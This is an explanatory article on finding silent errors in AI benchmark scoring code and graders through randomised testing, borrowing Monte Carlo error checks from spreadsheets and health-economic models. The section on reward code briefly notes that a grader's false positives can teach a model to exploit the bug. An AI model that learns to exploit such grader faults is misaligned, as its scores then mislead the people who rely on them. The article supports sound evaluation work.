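# Testing AI benchmark scoring code with randomised inputs

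## How AI benchmark scores are computed and why their errors stay hidden

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for turning a system's answers into a number. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model's score is the share of problems where its short final answer matches the stored one. The scoring code is all the software between a model's output and the reported number. It extracts the answer from the model's text, grades it and averages the grades, and often it also adds up costs and ranks models. Like other software, it contains logic errors, and some of them produce numbers that look normal. One low-effort way to look for such errors is to run the code on random inputs and check the results for anything impossible or odd. Hilary Emmett and Lawrence Goldman described this method for spreadsheets in 2004.

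Benchmark scores influence research because they help determine which model improvements count as useful, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring what Matters*. The scores also inform decisions about release and safety. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links accurate measurement to deployment decisions under the company's own risk policy and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

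### From a task to a score

An invented benchmark has 200 word problems. One reads, "Three children share 12 pencils equally. How many does each child get?" The benchmark stores the correct answer, called the key, as the text "4". The table traces one attempt at this problem.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | In the pencil problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the task | Stored question | Prompt | The question, plus "give a number" |
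| Model | Prompt | Free text | "Each child gets 4.00 pencils." |
| Parser | Free text | Short answer | "4.00" |
| Grader | Short answer and key | Verdict | "4.00" against "4": incorrect |
| Aggregator | All 200 verdicts | One score | A zero enters the average |

The evaluation harness is the program that gives tasks to the model, records what the model does and calls the grader. The grader decides whether, or how well, each attempt succeeded. People who train models often call the grader a verifier.

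The verdict in the table is wrong, because the model solved the problem. The programmer meant to check whether two numbers were equal but wrote a line that compares two strings of characters. The strings "4.00" and "4" differ, so the program records a zero and moves on to the next task. Suppose the model solves 160 of the 200 problems and writes 20 of those answers with decimals. It scores 70% instead of 80%. A second model that solves 150 and always writes whole numbers scores 75% and ranks higher.

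Published scoring tools handle this in different ways. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes a built-in grader in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), that compares text unless the benchmark's author turns on a numeric option. An example in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* takes the last number in the output and accepts it if it is within a relative tolerance of the answer key. The chip maker NVIDIA documents a scorer that strips commas and normalises trailing zeros, which would have accepted the pencil answer. One forgotten setting can therefore cause the error, and it could occur in many benchmarks, since 81.3% of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

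A fault similar to the "4.00" case appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader penalised "96.12" where the key was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less constrained agent program, so the rounding fault explains an unknown part of the increase.

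The steps before and after the grader go wrong too. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a biology benchmark in which one piece of matching code rewrote sample names with an underscore before the number and the next looked for names without it, so a correct name would not match. This error came to light only because the graders had tests of their own.

Finally, the aggregator needs a rule for attempts that have no verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four attempts: one correct, one incorrect, one where the scoring code crashed, and one where a language model acting as grader gave an unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and, if the run continues past the crash, reports an accuracy of 0.5. A harness that counted both as failures would report 0.25. *DUET* (2026) mentions a run that a grader judged excellent but that was recorded with a middling default score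 because the harness failed to register the real one. The averaging rule can also magnify a single mistake. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems divided into steps, credits a problem only if every step passes, so one false failure means an otherwise correct solution gets no credit, as *SciCode-Verified* (2026) points out.

### Errors that raise no alarm

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which stop a program or make it hang, from silent bugs, which lead to incorrect behaviour without a crash or an error message. In scoring code, a silent error is a fault that raises no error message and also gives a number in the expected range, since somebody would notice an accuracy of 140% even without an error message. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found four errors on two public leaderboards. All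 four were silent in this sense, and only recomputing the scores from lower-level records revealed them.

A grader can fail a correct attempt, such as "4.00" (a false negative), or pass a wrong one (a false positive). If the pencil grader only checked whether the key appeared somewhere in the answer, it would pass "14", because "14" contains a "4".

False negatives escape notice because a mistake by the model could always explain the failing score. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark in which agents repair or rebuild software and hidden programs grade the result. They logged 28 defects in their grading programs, and in all but one case they had first blamed the model. Twenty-four of the defects were false negatives and two were false positives.

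That ratio probably overstates how rare false positives are. People are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than an unexpected success, and the way they audit adds to the imbalance. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks by physicists. On four of them, the audit covered only questions where the graders had failed every attempt by one strong model. This saves expert time, but the audit of those four could not find wrong answers that the graders had passed.

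To catch any of these errors, a tester needs a test oracle, which is any means of telling whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* uses the term "implicit oracle" for one that detects only obvious faults, such as a crash. Programmers have implicit oracles without any extra work, but these miss silent errors. A benchmark's grader is itself an oracle for the model's answers, so testing the grader requires a second oracle that can tell whether "incorrect" was the right verdict on "4.00". Most benchmarks do not come with this second oracle.

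### Agents and training

A question-answering benchmark compares each answer string with a key once, in one function. In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools over many steps, for example to change flight bookings for a simulated customer, and there may be no short answer to compare. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, in which the agent may say it has booked the flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Outcomes can also be free text, code or edited files. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, see the lack of structure in such outcomes as one reason why a pass may not mean that the agent did the task.

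Liu also describes problems with timing and bookkeeping. The grader usually runs when an episode ends, so an agent that ends its conversations in an unexpected way may never get a grade, and harnesses tend to record a missing grade as a failure. Some graders replay the correct actions in the agent's environment, which can add entries to the agent's log. A test input for such a grader therefore consists of a final database state, a log and a way of stopping.

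Reward code is a grader whose output is used to train a model. The model produces attempts, the reward code scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The steps up to the verdict are the same as those in the table, but the score is then used to update the model instead of being reported in a results table. A false positive that would inflate a benchmark score therefore rewards the model for the faulty behaviour each time it appears in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) warns that the model can then learn the bug.

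### Faults in the code, the key and the task

The "4.00" case is a code fault: the code does not do what its author meant. Even when the code works as intended, a score can be misleading because the answer key is wrong or the task measures the wrong thing. If the key for the pencil problem held "5" by mistake, a faultless grader would reject every correct answer. As an example of a task that measures the wrong thing, Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles large ones. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in question.

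Testing scoring code with random inputs can find faults in the code because a tester can see that "4" and "4.00" should be marked the same way without knowing the correct answer to the problem. Audits have also found many wrong answer keys, which come to light when someone solves the problem again. Running the program cannot show whether a task measures the right ability.

Ansari and colleagues had to make these distinctions case by case. In one physics problem, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6·P/18. The benchmark's rule for comparing formulas scored the model's answer zero, so the auditors recorded a grader error. They classed wrong keys and ambiguous questions separately, as benchmark errors. A practical sign of a code fault is that it can be fixed without changing the answer key, as was true of the two bugs that the tests in *Scientific Agents*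 exposed.

Some cases are hard to classify. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, OpenAI found tests that enforce details that are not in the task description. The original developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, and the tests do that correctly, but the benchmark's builders used them to judge any solution, so testing the code against the developers' intentions would find nothing wrong.

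### Fixed test cases and random inputs

Developers usually check a grader with fixed test cases, each pairing one chosen input with its expected output. For the pencil grader, an author might write three tests, in which "4" should pass against the key "4", while "5" and an empty answer should fail. The faulty grader gets all three right because its author was thinking of whole numbers when writing both the comparison and the tests.

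*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, reports that testers tend to run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal failures, and attributes this to confirmation bias. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes the same bias in people who check their own spreadsheets. Even a correct test can miss a fault if it uses an input for which the fault doesn't change the output. In an example from *Teralizer* (2025), a function for absolute value returns x unchanged if x ≥ 0 and flips the sign otherwise. If the condition is changed to x = 0, the test abs(0) = 0 still passes, but the function now returns −5 for an input of 5.

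Random testing replaces the chosen input with a rule for drawing inputs, and the expected output with a property, a statement that must hold for every valid input. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* describes property-based testing as a method in which the user specifies the allowed inputs and the properties, and a program searches for a counterexample. For example, one property of the absolute value function is that its result is never negative. To test the pencil grader, the program could draw a whole number, write it in a random style (plain, with decimal zeros, with a leading plus sign, or with a leading space), and require the grader to return the same verdict for every style. If the four styles are equally likely, each draw has a one in four chance of using decimal zeros and exposing the fault.

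Randomised testing still depends on someone thinking of decimal zeros. If the program that draws inputs writes whole numbers only as "5" and never as "5.0", a million draws will not expose an error in how the scoring code handles decimal zeros. The choice of property matters as much. "Accuracy lies between 0 and 1" holds at both 70% and 80%, so checking it can't show which score is correct. A test writer can overlook the same problem when writing the rule for drawing inputs, or when choosing the property, as when writing test cases by hand.

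*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) compared property tests with existing hand-written tests on an air traffic control simulator, using 366 errors inserted on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. The property tests caught three errors that the hand-written tests missed, but missed 64 that the hand-written tests caught, partly because some properties took their expected value from the code under test. One test compared the width of an aircraft's holding pattern with a turn radius that the faulty code had computed. The error shrank the pattern by 24%, but the test passed because the radius shrank too.

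Canedo studied one system and wrote both sets of tests, so the proportions may not hold for other systems. In a broader study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) planted faults in 40 Python projects. They found that each property-based test caught about 50 times as many faults as the average unit test, which checks one small piece of code. Unit tests still caught more in total because there were so many of them. By Canedo's account of that study, unit tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 faults that any test detected, while property-based tests caught 467, including 245 that the unit tests missed.

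## Random simulation as an error check for spreadsheets

Financial analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate risk. They replace each uncertain number in a model, such as next year's sales, with a rule for drawing it at random, then recalculate the model thousands of times and count how often the project loses money. In *Identification of logical errors through Monte Carlo simulation* (presented in 2004, online edition 2010), Emmett and Goldman point out that these runs often have the secondary benefit of exposing mistakes in the formulas, though it takes a trained eye to recognise the warning signs.

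A financial model is much like the part of the scoring code that averages verdicts and adds up costs. Both use formulas to combine numbers into a single figure that usually nobody has worked out independently.

### The procedure

Emmett and Goldman's example is a spreadsheet that calculates a project's net present value (NPV), which is what the project's future income and costs are worth today. Its inputs include first-year sales, sales growth, cost of goods sold and operating expenses. The analyst works in Excel with Crystal Ball, an add-in that draws the random numbers and records the results.

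1. Choose the uncertain inputs and give each one a distribution in place of its single value. Past data should guide the choice. Without any, the analyst can reason from how the quantity behaves, or use a simple triangular distribution with sensible limits.
2. Mark the outputs that the program should record, in this case the NPV.
3. Step through a few single trials. Each click draws a value for every input and recalculates the sheet, so the analyst can watch the intermediate cells too.
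4. Run the full simulation. By default, Crystal Ball stops if a recorded output contains a calculation error, and it keeps the inputs that caused the error.
5. Read the histogram of each output, including its lowest and highest values.
6. Recover the inputs behind any strange output. The analyst specifies a range, such as every NPV below a certain figure, and the program lists the trials that landed there. It can also paste one of those sets of inputs back into the sheet.
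7. Compare the sensitivity chart with expectation. This chart ranks the inputs by how strongly they correlate with the output across all trials. If the ranking looks wrong, draw a tornado chart, which changes one input at a time and shows how far the output moves.

The analyst needs to recover the inputs because a histogram alone doesn't show whether an extreme result is an error. A huge loss might come from a broken formula, or it might be correct for a year with terrible sales. With the inputs back in the sheet, the analyst can follow the calculation cell by cell to find out which. If there was a fault, the analyst can use the same inputs again to check the repair.

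### A tax formula that passes its tests

Suppose a small, invented model has one input, sales. Profit is sales minus fixed costs of 100 and minus variable costs of 20% of sales. Tax is 25% of profit. In symbols, with sales written as S:

profit = S − 100 − 0.2S = 0.8S − 100

tax = 0.25 × profit = 0.2S − 25

The company pays no tax when it makes a loss, so the tax cell should show zero whenever profit is negative. The author forgot this. Sales are usually around 150, and the author tests the sheet at 140, 150 and 160.

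| Sales | Profit | Tax in the sheet | Correct tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 150 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 160 | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | −100 | −25 | 0 |

All three tests pass. If sales can take any value from 0 to 300 with equal probability, tax is negative whenever sales are below 125, which happens in about 42% of trials (125/300). The histogram of tax runs from −25 to 35, and anyone who knows that this tax can't be negative will see the problem. Recovering one of the bad trials shows how the fault affects the result. At sales of 50, the company loses 60 before tax, but the sheet adds a tax refund of 15 and reports a loss of only 45.

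The average would not have revealed the error, because the faulty sheet's mean tax across the simulation is 5, exactly the tax at normal sales. The correct mean is about 10.2, but the sheet's author has no reason to know that. This is why Emmett and Goldman look at the whole range of outputs.

The choice of distribution matters at least as much. If the author draws sales from the range 130 to 170, no trial will produce a negative tax, however many are run. If sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, about 0.6% of trials will produce one, or some 60 in 10,000. These would barely show in the histogram, but the recorded minimum would still be below zero.

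### Warning signs

The most obvious sign of a problem is a calculation error, which leaves a cell with no valid result. Emmett and Goldman list square roots of negative numbers, divisions by zero, failed table lookups and financial functions that do not converge. Such errors can be legitimate. For example, a project that only loses money may have no internal rate of return. Crystal Ball can discard these trials and continue, but Emmett and Goldman advise doing so only after ruling out a flaw in the spreadsheet's logic. People who run AI benchmarks must likewise decide whether to discard a trial when a grader crashes.

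A histogram with a single bar is also suspicious. If the inputs change in every trial but the output doesn't, the output probably no longer depends on them. Emmett and Goldman blame accidental overwriting. Simulation add-ins often conflict with Excel's cell protection, so people leave cells unlocked, and then somebody types a number over a formula. In the tax model, a 5 typed over the tax formula would pass a test at sales of 150 but give a tax of 5 in every trial.

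Other outputs, like the negative tax, vary but go beyond a theoretical limit. Emmett and Goldman's example is a cash-flow model in which a balance that reaches zero must stay there for the rest of the period. The formula is easy to repair, but modellers often overlook the problem because they seldom try worst cases while building the sheet.

The remaining signs concern the inputs. In the NPV model, the sensitivity chart ranked operating expenses (as a percentage of sales) as the most influential input, but experience suggested that first-year sales should matter much more than the chart showed. In such a case, Emmett and Goldman first check the input distributions, because a common cause is percentages entered inconsistently, such as 5 in one cell and 0.05 in another. If the distributions are fine, they trace the formulas that should depend on the input. Here, one formula contained a typed-in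 figure for Year 1 sales instead of a reference to the input cell. The NPV still varied with the other inputs, and every value could have been plausible, so only the ranking of the inputs revealed the fault.

After the repair, the chart still looked odd because growth in the cost of goods sold correlated positively with NPV, as if rising costs made the project more profitable. The model was correct, though a sign error in a formula could have produced the same pattern. The analyst had set a positive correlation between sales growth and cost growth in Crystal Ball. Trials with fast-growing costs therefore tended to have fast-growing sales too, and the extra sales more than paid for the extra costs. In the tornado chart, which held sales growth constant, higher cost growth lowered the NPV slightly, as it should.

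Correlation between inputs can reverse the sign of an input's correlation with the output. Suppose a project's value rises by 2 for each percentage point of sales growth and falls by 1 for each point of cost growth, and both growth rates vary by the same amount. If they vary independently, the correlation between cost growth and value is −0.45. If the two growth rates have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, it becomes +0.45 with the same formula. A tester who finds a wrong sign should therefore vary that input alone before looking for a bug. The tornado chart, however, can miss a fault that appears only when two inputs are unusual at the same time.

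### Reaching rare cases on purpose

Emmett and Goldman choose distributions that describe real uncertainty, because their simulation is mainly meant to estimate risk. Such distributions rarely produce unlikely values, which are often the ones a tester wants. Vose Software's *Error checking*, a help page for another simulation add-in, ModelRisk, recommends changing the distributions during the test, but saving the model under a different name first so that nobody later uses the altered version by accident.

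A tester can truncate a distribution so that the program draws only from part of it. An example on the page takes a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long upper tail) with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and restricts it to values above 30. Every trial then tests the model with values that would otherwise come up in only about one draw in 200. In the tax model with bell-shaped sales, restricting sales to values below 125 raises the share of negative results from 0.6% to 100%.

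Vose Software suggests raising the probability of events that either happen or don't. If a machine breaks down in 10% of trials, the tester can raise this to 50% and watch the model with and without the breakdown. This is most useful for combinations of events. Two independent events that each have a 10% chance occur together in one trial out of 100, but if the tester raises both chances to 70%, they occur together in about half the trials.

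Extreme inputs do not always produce the most extreme outputs. In Vose Software's example, a car driving over a slatted bridge shakes most when the frequency of the bumps is close to the car's natural frequency, which may be in the middle of the range. Similarly, the "4.00" fault in the pencil grader depends on how a number is written, not its size.

Vose Software also has a trick that involves no random draws. The tester replaces the contents of an input cell with the formula =NA(), which makes Excel display the error code #N/A. Every cell that depends on the input then shows the same code, unless a formula on the way intercepts errors. This would have exposed the typed-in Year 1 sales in seconds, because the revenue cell would have kept showing an ordinary number. However, the tester has to look at the intermediate cells. If operating expenses also depend on first-year sales, the error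 code reaches the NPV through them, and the NPV cell looks properly connected. The trick also can't reveal whether a formula uses an input correctly, because a formula that adds costs when it should subtract them still passes on the error code.

### Writing down the expected range first

Emmett and Goldman warn against relying on gut feeling, since people who know a spreadsheet well are not objective reviewers of it. It is easy to think of reasons why a histogram looks right after seeing it. One remedy they mention is back-casting, which tests the model on randomly sampled historical data. Another is Yirsaw Ayalew's method, in which the developer writes down the expected range of each result for an independent auditor to use.

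Ayalew, Clermont and Mittermeir (2008), in *Detecting Errors in Spreadsheets*, compare the following for each formula cell:

- the value that the spreadsheet computes from its current inputs
- the interval in which the user expects the value to lie
- the interval that the formula gives when each input is replaced by its whole range, which a program works out by interval arithmetic

A cell is suspect if its computed value lies outside the expected interval, or if the expected interval is not fully inside the calculated interval.

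Suppose the user of the tax model gives sales a range of 0 to 300 and expects tax to be between 0 and 35, but somebody has typed 150 into the profit formula in place of the reference to sales. The calculated interval for tax then contains only the value 5. The expected interval doesn't fit inside it, so the program marks the cell without drawing any random numbers.

The missing floor is harder to catch this way. At sales of 150, the tax of 5 is inside the expected interval of 0 to 35, which is itself inside the calculated interval of −40 to 50. The program marks nothing until somebody enters sales below 125. A user can see that the calculated interval goes below zero, but its lower end is misleading, because the faulty formula never gives less than −25. The interval reaches −40 because sales appear twice in the profit formula, and simple interval arithmetic combines the lowest revenue (0)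 with the variable costs (60) of the highest revenue. A random trial avoids this error because it uses one value of sales throughout.

Ayalew and colleagues aim the method mainly at formulas that refer to the wrong cell or sum the wrong range. They acknowledge that a mismatch may also mean the user's expectation was wrong. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) notes that intervals cover a much broader range of cases than fixed test scenarios. Expected intervals are useful even without interval arithmetic, because an analyst who writes "0 to 35" before running the simulation has to explain every result outside that range.

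A strange value in one cell often comes from a fault in another. *Spreadsheet Debugging* (Ayalew and Mittermeir, 2008) describes a way to trace such a value to its source. In its example, a user copied a cost formula down a column without making its reference to cell D4 absolute, so the copies referred to the wrong cells. Interval testing marked cells D6 and D7 and the total in D9. D9 depends on D6 and D7, and D7 depends on D6. D6 depends on no other marked cell, so the program directs the user to check it first. Recording intermediate values as well as the final output is therefore useful in a randomised check.

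### Evidence that the check finds errors

Emmett and Goldman demonstrate the method on one simple project model and give no detection rate, whereas Ravi and Coblenz counted how many of their planted faults the tests caught. Emmett and Goldman also worked for Decisioneering, the company that made Crystal Ball, and so had a commercial interest in further uses for it. The faults they describe are easy to reproduce, and readers can verify the tax example themselves, so there is little doubt that simulation can expose such errors, but how often it does so in real spreadsheets is unknown. They describe simulation as a final reality check and say that it should not replace a structured review of the model's logic.

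Emmett and Goldman support the need for random simulation with a survey of Australian spreadsheet developers, Hall's *A risk and control-oriented study of the practices of spreadsheet application developers* (1996). Most of the developers were graduates, and most of their spreadsheets were large and of moderate or high importance. According to Emmett and Goldman, 63% of the developers agreed that they should test with data outside the normal range, and 33% said that they did. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the tests found. A developer who typed in one very large number by hand could have answered yes.

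Later surveys suggest that extreme values became fairly common in testing while random ones stayed rare. In SERP (2015), an online survey of spreadsheet users from Dartmouth College, 45.9% said they test extreme cases, 67.4% said they use common sense, and 17.1% said they never test at all. Roy, Hermans and Van Deursen (2017), in *Spreadsheet testing in practice*, interviewed 12 users from nine countries. Only one mentioned testing with randomly selected inputs. Seven had built permanent checks into their sheets, such as a formula that tests whether credits and debits add up to zero. None used a testing tool or knew that such tools existed. Practical experience with random testing of spreadsheets therefore seems limited.

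Health economics has come closest to a proper trial of this method. Researchers build models that estimate the costs and health benefits of a treatment, often to support a decision about public funding. Most jurisdictions already require them to run the model on thousands of random draws, and the same runs can be used to check for errors. *Validating Health Economic Models With the Probabilistic Analysis Check dashBOARD* (Pouwels, Kroeze and colleagues, 2024) presents PACBOARD, a tool built for this check. A reviewer uploads the drawn inputs and the resulting outputs, and the tool looks for impossible values and relationships. It doesn't need the model's code, which developers often keep private.

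To test the tool, Pouwels and colleagues wrote two simple models of a treatment for advanced breast cancer and ran 10,000 draws through each. Patients in these models are free of progression, have progressed disease or are dead. The researchers planted eight errors in one model. Six made an input impossible:

- a negative utility (a number for quality of life, where 1 is full health)
- a utility above 1
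- a negative probability
- a probability above 1
- a negative cost
- a negative relative risk

The other two errors affected outputs. One gave a negative total for health gains, and the other made a total larger after discounting (counting future benefits for less than present ones) than before it. In the second model, the researchers set one input so low in some draws that the survival curves crossed, meaning more patients were alive without progression than were alive at all. PACBOARD flagged all eight errors and the crossing curves.

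The perfect score came from an easy test. The researchers chose both the errors and the checks, and most of the errors correspond directly to a check, such as a negative cost and a rule that costs must be positive. Every error produced something impossible. None left all the numbers plausible, as the typed-in Year 1 sales did, so the study can't show how many silent errors would get through. It also provides more evidence about bad inputs than about bad formulas. Pouwels and colleagues note that their models were relatively simple and that the tool's usefulness for complex ones remains untested.

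One part of PACBOARD does address plausible but wrong results. It fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from its inputs, so the reviewer can check whether each coefficient has the expected sign. A regression estimates the effect of one input with the others held constant, so it can often resolve the puzzle of the correlated growth rates without rerunning the model. In the test, it explained 86% of the variation in the output. It predicted less well when the treatment was cost-effective. That result was rarer, and Pouwels and colleagues say it may come from more unlikely combinations of inputs. A reviewer can therefore use the regression to check the general direction of an effect, but needs the original model to check results in the tails.

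Pouwels and colleagues took many of their checks from TECH-VER, a checklist for verifying health-economic models. It includes extreme-value tests with predicted results. For example, the reviewer sets the rate of side effects to zero, which should lower costs and raise health gains, and then to a very high level, which should do the reverse. The checklist also includes a check that the basic tests hold in every random draw, with suggested code to stop the simulation as soon as something like a negative probability appears. Reviewers run these tests early because they are quick. They read the formulas cell by cell only for the most important calculations and where a result is unexpected. *A Cardiovascular Care Pathway Supported by Remote Patient Management* is a cost-effectiveness study whose researchers published their completed checklist.

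Other health modellers have used similar tests without adopting the whole checklist. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of salt reformulation and increasing access to leisure centres* describes running a model with salt consumption cut by 0% and by 100%, partly to detect coding errors. The results were as expected. *Cost-effectiveness of an integrated lifestyle intervention for obesity in southern Italy* reports 84 automated tests, one of which checks that a relative risk stays between two limits in every random draw. These cases show that the check is practical, but not how well it finds errors, because a clean result may mean that the model has no faults or that the tests missed them.

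### The case for reading every formula

Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors for many years, recommends a different method. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), he argues against execution testing, in which someone enters values and checks the results, for most spreadsheets. He considers the standard advice to try typical and extreme values insufficient because people tend to choose values that confirm their work, many failures occur only with a particular combination of inputs, and the number of combinations quickly becomes enormous. Drawing inputs at random removes some human bias. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) names two programs, Help Me Test and AutoTest, that generate spreadsheet test cases automatically.

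Panko's more serious objection is that spreadsheets usually have no test oracle. They rarely crash, and often nobody has done the calculation anywhere else. Known limits, such as that a tax can't be negative, partly solve this. Panko also doubts the value of looking over results to see whether they seem reasonable, which is much of what a person does with a histogram. He finds no evidence that this substantially reduces errors, and he cites research in which people were poor at recognising even serious ones. This is a good reason to write down limits in advance and have a program check every trial against them.

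Panko recommends logic inspection, in which a team reads every formula in the sheet. In his experiment, students first looked for errors alone and then met in teams of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and teams found 83%, and the gain came from errors that individuals had the most trouble finding. He estimates that developers leave uncorrected errors in 2% to 5% of formulas. A sheet with 500 separate formulas would have 10 to 25 errors, and a team that performed as well as his students would miss about two to four.

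These numbers are better than anything available for simulation, but they come from a laboratory, and results for ordinary program code are lower. In one experiment that Panko cites, individuals found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Inspection is also slow. Panko suggests reading 100 to 200 lines of code an hour in sessions of at most two hours, and the studies he cites found fewer errors when people read faster. A simulation of the tax model takes a few minutes to set up, and the author can repeat it after every change.

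The detection rates also can't be compared with PACBOARD's perfect score, because the faults were of different kinds. In the tax model, the formula multiplies profit by 25% and looks complete to a reader, but it lacks a floor at zero. Panko notes that people have difficulty recognising omissions. The simulation reveals this one by producing a negative tax. Suppose the floor is in place but the author has typed a tax rate of 15% instead of 25%. The simulated tax is zero when the company makes a loss and rises with sales when it makes a profit, so nothing looks wrong. But a reader who compares the formula with the tax rules will notice the wrong rate.

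Panko makes one exception to his advice against execution testing. After somebody changes a spreadsheet, a tester can rerun old inputs to check whether the parts that should have stayed the same still give the same results. The earlier version serves as the oracle. Random draws work well here because a program can run both versions on the same 10,000 sets of inputs and list every difference. But if the floor was already missing before the change, both versions will give the same negative tax, and the comparison will miss the error.

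## Choosing how widely and how often to sample

In the tax example, one random trial had a 42% chance of exposing the missing floor when sales ranged from 0 to 300, a 0.6% chance when sales followed a narrow bell curve, and no chance when sales stayed between 130 and 170. This chance is the failure rate, written θ (theta), which is the probability that one input drawn from a given distribution triggers a given fault. The formula had the same fault in all three cases, so θ depends on the tester's choice of inputs as well as on the code.

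### How many draws a fault takes

One draw misses the fault with probability 1 − θ. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

For a 95% chance of a hit, the tester sets (1 − θ)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ). The numerator is about −3, and for small θ the denominator is close to −θ, so n is about 3/θ. For a 99% chance, n is about 4.6/θ. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 (θ = 0.001) therefore needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance and 4,603 for a 99% chance. With 1,000 draws, the tester misses it 37% of the time.

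The missing tax floor needs six draws with sales between 0 and 300 and about 480 with the narrow bell curve.

Simulation manuals often recommend a number of trials for purposes other than finding faults. Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* suggests 1,000 to 2,000 trials for a stable histogram and 2,000 to 3,000 for a stable tornado chart, where "stable" means that more trials would not visibly change the chart. A histogram of 2,000 trials can look smooth, but those trials still have a 14% chance of missing a fault with θ = 0.001.

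The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If only one in ten of the inputs that trigger a fault leads to an impossible output, the tester needs ten times as many draws.

### What a clean run shows

If n draws produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that θ, the chance that a single draw triggers the fault, is below about 3/n. If θ were higher, the run would have had at least a 95% chance of hitting the fault. For 10,000 draws without a failure, the limit is about 0.03%.

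Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group, with n as the subgroup's size. Likewise, in software testing, if only 100 of 10,000 test answers contain a negative number, the limit on the failure rate for negative answers is 3%.

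The limit applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. After the tax sheet passes 10,000 trials with sales between 130 and 170, its author can be confident that it very rarely fails in that range, but it fails in 42% of trials with sales between 0 and 300.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argue that estimating how often a program will fail in use requires inputs that resemble normal use, while peculiar inputs are better for finding faults. They calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure, on inputs drawn at random from normal use. For a grader, a sample of real model answers can show how often it is wrong in practice. Strange answers are more likely to expose a bug, but scoring them all correctly is weak evidence about the error rate on ordinary answers.

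### What a wider range gains and costs

Suppose a benchmark's numerical answers are usually around 100, and its scoring code has two faults. First, the parser stops at commas, so it turns "1,250" into "1" and fails on every answer of 1,000 or more. The second fault affects only answers between 99.5 and 100.5, perhaps because of a badly written rule for percentages.

The tester could draw answers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, or from a uniform distribution, in which every value from 0 to 1,000,000 is equally likely. A third option is a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000,000, which makes each tenfold range equally likely, so values from 1 to 10 come up as often as values from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The last row of the table combines several sources.

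| Input distribution | Chance of 1,000 or more | Draws for 95% | Chance of 99.5 to 100.5 | Draws for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100, SD 50 | about 1 in 10^72 | out of reach | 0.8% | 374 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000,000 | 50% | 5 | 0.07% | about 4,100 |
| Mixture | 28% | 10 | 2.3% | 127 |

Sampling from the normal distribution never exposes the comma fault in practice, because 1,000 is 18 standard deviations above the mean. Sampling from the uniform distribution exposes it at once but hardly ever produces an answer near 100. Also, if the code rejects all answers above 5,000, for example, 99.5% of the uniform draws test only that rejection.

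The mixture takes 40% of its draws from the normal distribution, 40% from the log-uniform one, and 20% from a short list: 0, 1, 99, 100, 101, 999, 1,000, 1,001, 999,999 and 1,000,000. These are boundary values, which lie at or next to a point where the code might change its behaviour. A programmer who writes "less than 100" instead of "at most 100" creates a fault at exactly 100, and a continuous distribution will almost never produce that value.

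A tester who does not know which faults are present is better off with the mixture than with any single range in the table, because 127 draws from it give each fault at least a 95% chance of being hit. If a source supplies 40% of the draws, the mixture's failure rate is at least 40% of that source's own rate, so mixing multiplies the draws needed by at most about 2.5. The list is less reliable because the tester has to guess which values to include. If it left out 100, the second fault would need about 860 draws, still far fewer than the log-uniform distribution needs alone.

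### Faults that need two conditions at once

Some faults appear only when two unusual things happen together, such as a negative answer written with a comma. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing both together at least once. Raising both chances to 50%, as Vose Software recommends for rare events, reduces this to 11. With three such conditions, the tester needs about 3 million draws at 1% each, or 23 at 50% each.

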